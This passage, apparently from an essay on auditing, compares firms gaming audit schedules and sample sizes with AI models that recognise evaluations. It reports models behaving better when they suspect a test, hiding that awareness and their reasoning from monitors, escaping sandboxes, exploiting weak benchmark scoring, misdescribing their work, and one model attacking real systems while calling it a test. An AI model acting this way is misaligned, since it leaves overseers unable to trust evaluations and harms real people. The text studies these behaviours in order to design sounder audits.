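Burnat and Davidson also tested an auditor who starts with two scheduled checks and, after seeing a gap of more than 4 points, checks every later report. If the firm misstates every report, four misstated reports go unchecked, compared with eight when the auditor makes four checks and never adds any. But a firm that knows the two dates reports honestly on both, never triggers the extra checks and misstates the other ten reports. An auditor who plans to follow up suspicions therefore needs some checks that the firm can't foresee.

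The simulation shows that a random schedule gives no protection once the firm has seen it. However, the data are invented, and the auditor knows the true figure exactly, which real auditors rarely do. The firm has no costs or profits, so the results can't show which strategy would be profitable. The firm also keeps misstating after the auditor has caught it. Burnat and Davidson do not estimate how often real firms behave this way.

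If the underlying records stay on file, auditors don't need a secret schedule. They can wait until the developer has submitted its reports and then draw the ones to check, as the PCAOB could safely announce its selections once an audit firm had locked its files.

### Hiding a misstatement in a small sample

A firm can also get a false figure past the auditor by basing it on less evidence. In the simulation, the auditor flags a report only if it differs from the truth by more than the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the reported share and n is the number of cases behind it. If the reported share is 50 per cent and n is 1,000 alerts, the threshold is 3.1 percentage points, so the auditor flags a 5-point misstatement. If the developer uses only 100 alerts, the threshold rises to 9.8 points and the auditor attributes the same misstatement to chance. Checking all 12 reports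 instead of four would not help, because each would pass. The report also contains no information about the 900 alerts that the developer left out.

Burnat and Davidson address this with a minimum sample size. Their auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases, which catches a firm that shrinks its sample at the first check. A firm that uses exactly 500 cases also gains nothing, because the threshold is then 4.4 points.

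However, this rule also flags an honest firm that had only 100 alerts. An auditor who knows how many alerts there were can avoid this by requiring firms with few alerts to report on all of them, because a complete count has no sampling error to allow for.

Auditors who check often will also accuse some honest firms by chance. In the simulation, an honest firm with 1,000 cases and four checks had a 17 to 20 per cent chance of at least one false flag. A stricter threshold cut that to 6.5 per cent or less, but auditors then took longer to catch a firm that calculated five defensible versions of its figure and reported the highest. With checks on every third report, the stricter threshold raised the average delay before detection from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

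### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6 per cent for some later experimental models. By autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was in a test, according to Fortune (2025).

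The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published a much higher figure in December 2026. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

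To interpret a number like this, an evaluator also needs to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. A model that suspects a test in 96 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real sessions is good at telling them apart. If the figure for real sessions is 90 per cent, the model suspects a test almost all the time, and its behaviour in tests may be fairly typical of its behaviour in ordinary use.

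A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. An evaluator who counted only what the models wrote would have wrongly concluded that awareness had fallen.

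Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model with this ability can presumably also recognise a test without writing that down.

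Developers can therefore look inside the model as well. Anthropic does this for Mythos 5.2 in three steps, which cheema (2026) describes in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Automated auditors put the model in many test situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness, and 2 to 5 means weak signs or signs unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice.

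Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's 43 per cent is consistent with AISI's 96 per cent, because the two used different tests and Anthropic counted only cases in which awareness seemed to affect a choice.

Internal readings can also miss states that the tool was not built to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

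### Recognising a test and acting on it

Awareness makes a test misleading only if it changes what the model does. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let r₁ be its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and r₀ its rate in the others. The evaluator observes

r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If r₁ and r₀ are equal, the result is sound however often the model recognises the test. If the model instead behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, r₁ is zero and r₀ is r/(1 − a).

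Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The rate for the earlier Mythos 5 was 39 per cent. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43 per cent of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its rate in the rest would be 5.4 per cent, still far below that of Mythos 5. If it recognised 96 per cent, its rate in the rest would be 78 per cent, twice that of Mythos 5. Neither awareness figure comes from the sandbox test, and perfect behaviour is an extreme assumption, but the range is too wide to interpret the 3.1 per cent without knowing how awareness affects behaviour.

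That is cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. The card gives the share of transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, but hardly any estimate of whether those choices got better or worse, or by how much. A choice counted in the 43 per cent could be as harmless as double-checking an answer.

Researchers can measure the effect directly by changing whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 and 53 per cent). Fable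 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so this result is also relevant to the Mythos figures. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Another method is to weaken or strengthen the model's internal signal that it is being tested. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. When Anthropic suppressed the signal in Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse (*System Card*, April 2026). When the company did the same with its next model, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness more often than its predecessors, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. The size of the effect evidently varies between models, so developers have to measure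 it for each one.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and gave it real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into real software.

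Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So a model's written belief that nothing is real does not excuse what it does, and may be a rationalisation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model thought it was in one.

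An auditor therefore learns more from a failed test than from a passed one, as a bank examiner does with hand-picked loan files. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

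### Models and factory staff

In some ways, a model in a test resembles the staff of an inspected factory or hospital. Both may behave better when there are signs that someone is watching, so an inspector who only watches will overestimate their ordinary performance. Familiar questions are also easier for both to handle well.

Unannounced visits work well in factories, where staff prepare if they know the date, but they do little against evaluation awareness. A model normally detects a test from its content, for example because the task is oddly tidy or the temptation too convenient. Running the test at an unexpected time therefore makes it no harder to recognise.

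Surprise visits also make it expensive for a factory to keep up appearances. This matters less for a model, because more frequent tests don't make it harder for the model to behave well in them.

The Ranbaxy staff who backdated forms knew what they were hiding, whereas a model may behave differently in tests simply because its training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that looked like tests. The experiments above show a difference in behaviour but can't establish that the model intends to deceive anyone, though the results mislead an auditor whether or not it does.

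AI evaluators also have some advantages over factory inspectors. They can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and change one sentence, and they can sometimes read its internal states. Because every copy of a model is the same, what they learn about one copy applies to the others in the same circumstances, whereas an inspector who watches a careful operator on the day shift learns little about the night shift.

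### Holding back the test content

Answers to published tests leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a public test of how well models find obscure information on the web, have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. It also reports that in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained the answers. Auditors can prevent this by using tasks they have never published.

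Auditors also have to keep the tasks secret from the developer, which is harder. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer's logs may contain a copy of the tasks. A held-back task is therefore fully secret only the first time it is used. Auditors can forbid the developer to keep the logs or train on them, but they should also replace some of the tasks in every audit.

An auditor who uses both old and new tasks can also check whether the developer or the model has adapted to the published ones, which neither set would show alone. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 200 published tasks and in 18 of 200 new ones of the same kind and difficulty. The gap is far too large to be chance and suggests such adaptation.

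Withholding test content prevents rehearsal, but a model can still recognise a test it has never seen. If the new tasks look as artificial as the old ones, the model may behave equally well on both, and comparing the results will not reveal the problem.

### Records of real use

An auditor can avoid the problem of a model recognising a test by examining work it has already done, much as an inspector can read batch records instead of watching operators. A model can also suspect a test during real work, but that suspicion is then part of its ordinary behaviour, and the records include its effects.

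Auditors can also use transcripts drawn at random, as in the quarterly plan, to check whether test results match real behaviour. They pick a common kind of task and compare how often the model takes forbidden shortcuts in tests and in real sessions. If it does so in 2 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of similar real sessions, the tests are too easy to recognise or unrealistic in some other way.

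Any random draw of transcripts can easily miss rare, serious behaviour. Even if 3,000 sessions show no problems, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand cases a day for a model that handles a million sessions a day. Most sessions also give the model no opportunity to do serious harm. Auditors could concentrate on those that do, such as sessions where the model had access to passwords, but they can't observe how it would handle a situation that has never come up. Customers may also object to outsiders reading their sessions.

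A new model has no record of public use when the developer decides whether to release it. But it may have records of use inside the company, as Mythos Preview did, and the developer could let auditors sample them before release.

### Tests that resemble ordinary work

Auditors still need tests for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, and these tests should look like the model's normal work. An auditor can start from a real session and change only the decision they want to observe. They can then mix these tests with an equal number of unaltered sessions and ask the model which are which. If the model is right about half the time, its answers are no better than guessing, though it may still recognise tests without reporting it.

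The results for Fable 5.2 suggest that realism matters in test tasks, because an auditor who used only obvious traps would have overrated the model's honesty. It completed most of peralice's own set of tempting tasks without cheating, and seemed almost unbelievably honest on them. But it cheated on a task from an ordinary public benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

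Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and some of them used it against real systems. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. Some of these measures may make a test easier to recognise, since ordinary work seldom takes place in a sealed network. For the most dangerous abilities, auditors should accept less realistic tests and rely more on records to find out how the model usually behaves.

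### Can anyone dispute a secret test?

A developer that fails a secret test can object that it cannot check the result. The task may have been ambiguous, or the scoring wrong. Graders do make mistakes, and reading the transcripts does not always show whether one has. When peralice first read the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Other researchers can't repeat a secret test either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared system cards for transparency and verifiability with only the published documents to work from. Secret tests would leave such reviewers with even less to check.

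Auditors can meet much of this objection by keeping only the individual tasks secret. As with the Fed's stress test, a developer is entitled to know the standard, so auditors can publish what counts as a failure, how they score it and a few sample tasks. To prove later that they did not change the test to get a particular result, they can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set of tasks before testing. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a task.

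If the model fails, the developer should see the transcripts of the failures and be able to challenge them with a second evaluator, who can rerun the same tasks. This reveals the failed tasks, but the auditor can keep the others secret. Once a set of tasks is too old to use, the auditor can publish all of it so that anyone can look for faults and, if the model is still available, repeat the test.

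These steps take time and money, and a public critic may wait a year or more to see the evidence. That delay is acceptable when the result leads to a repair or further investigation. If a regulator wants to fine a developer or block a model, the developer should see the evidence first, even if the auditor can never use those tasks again.
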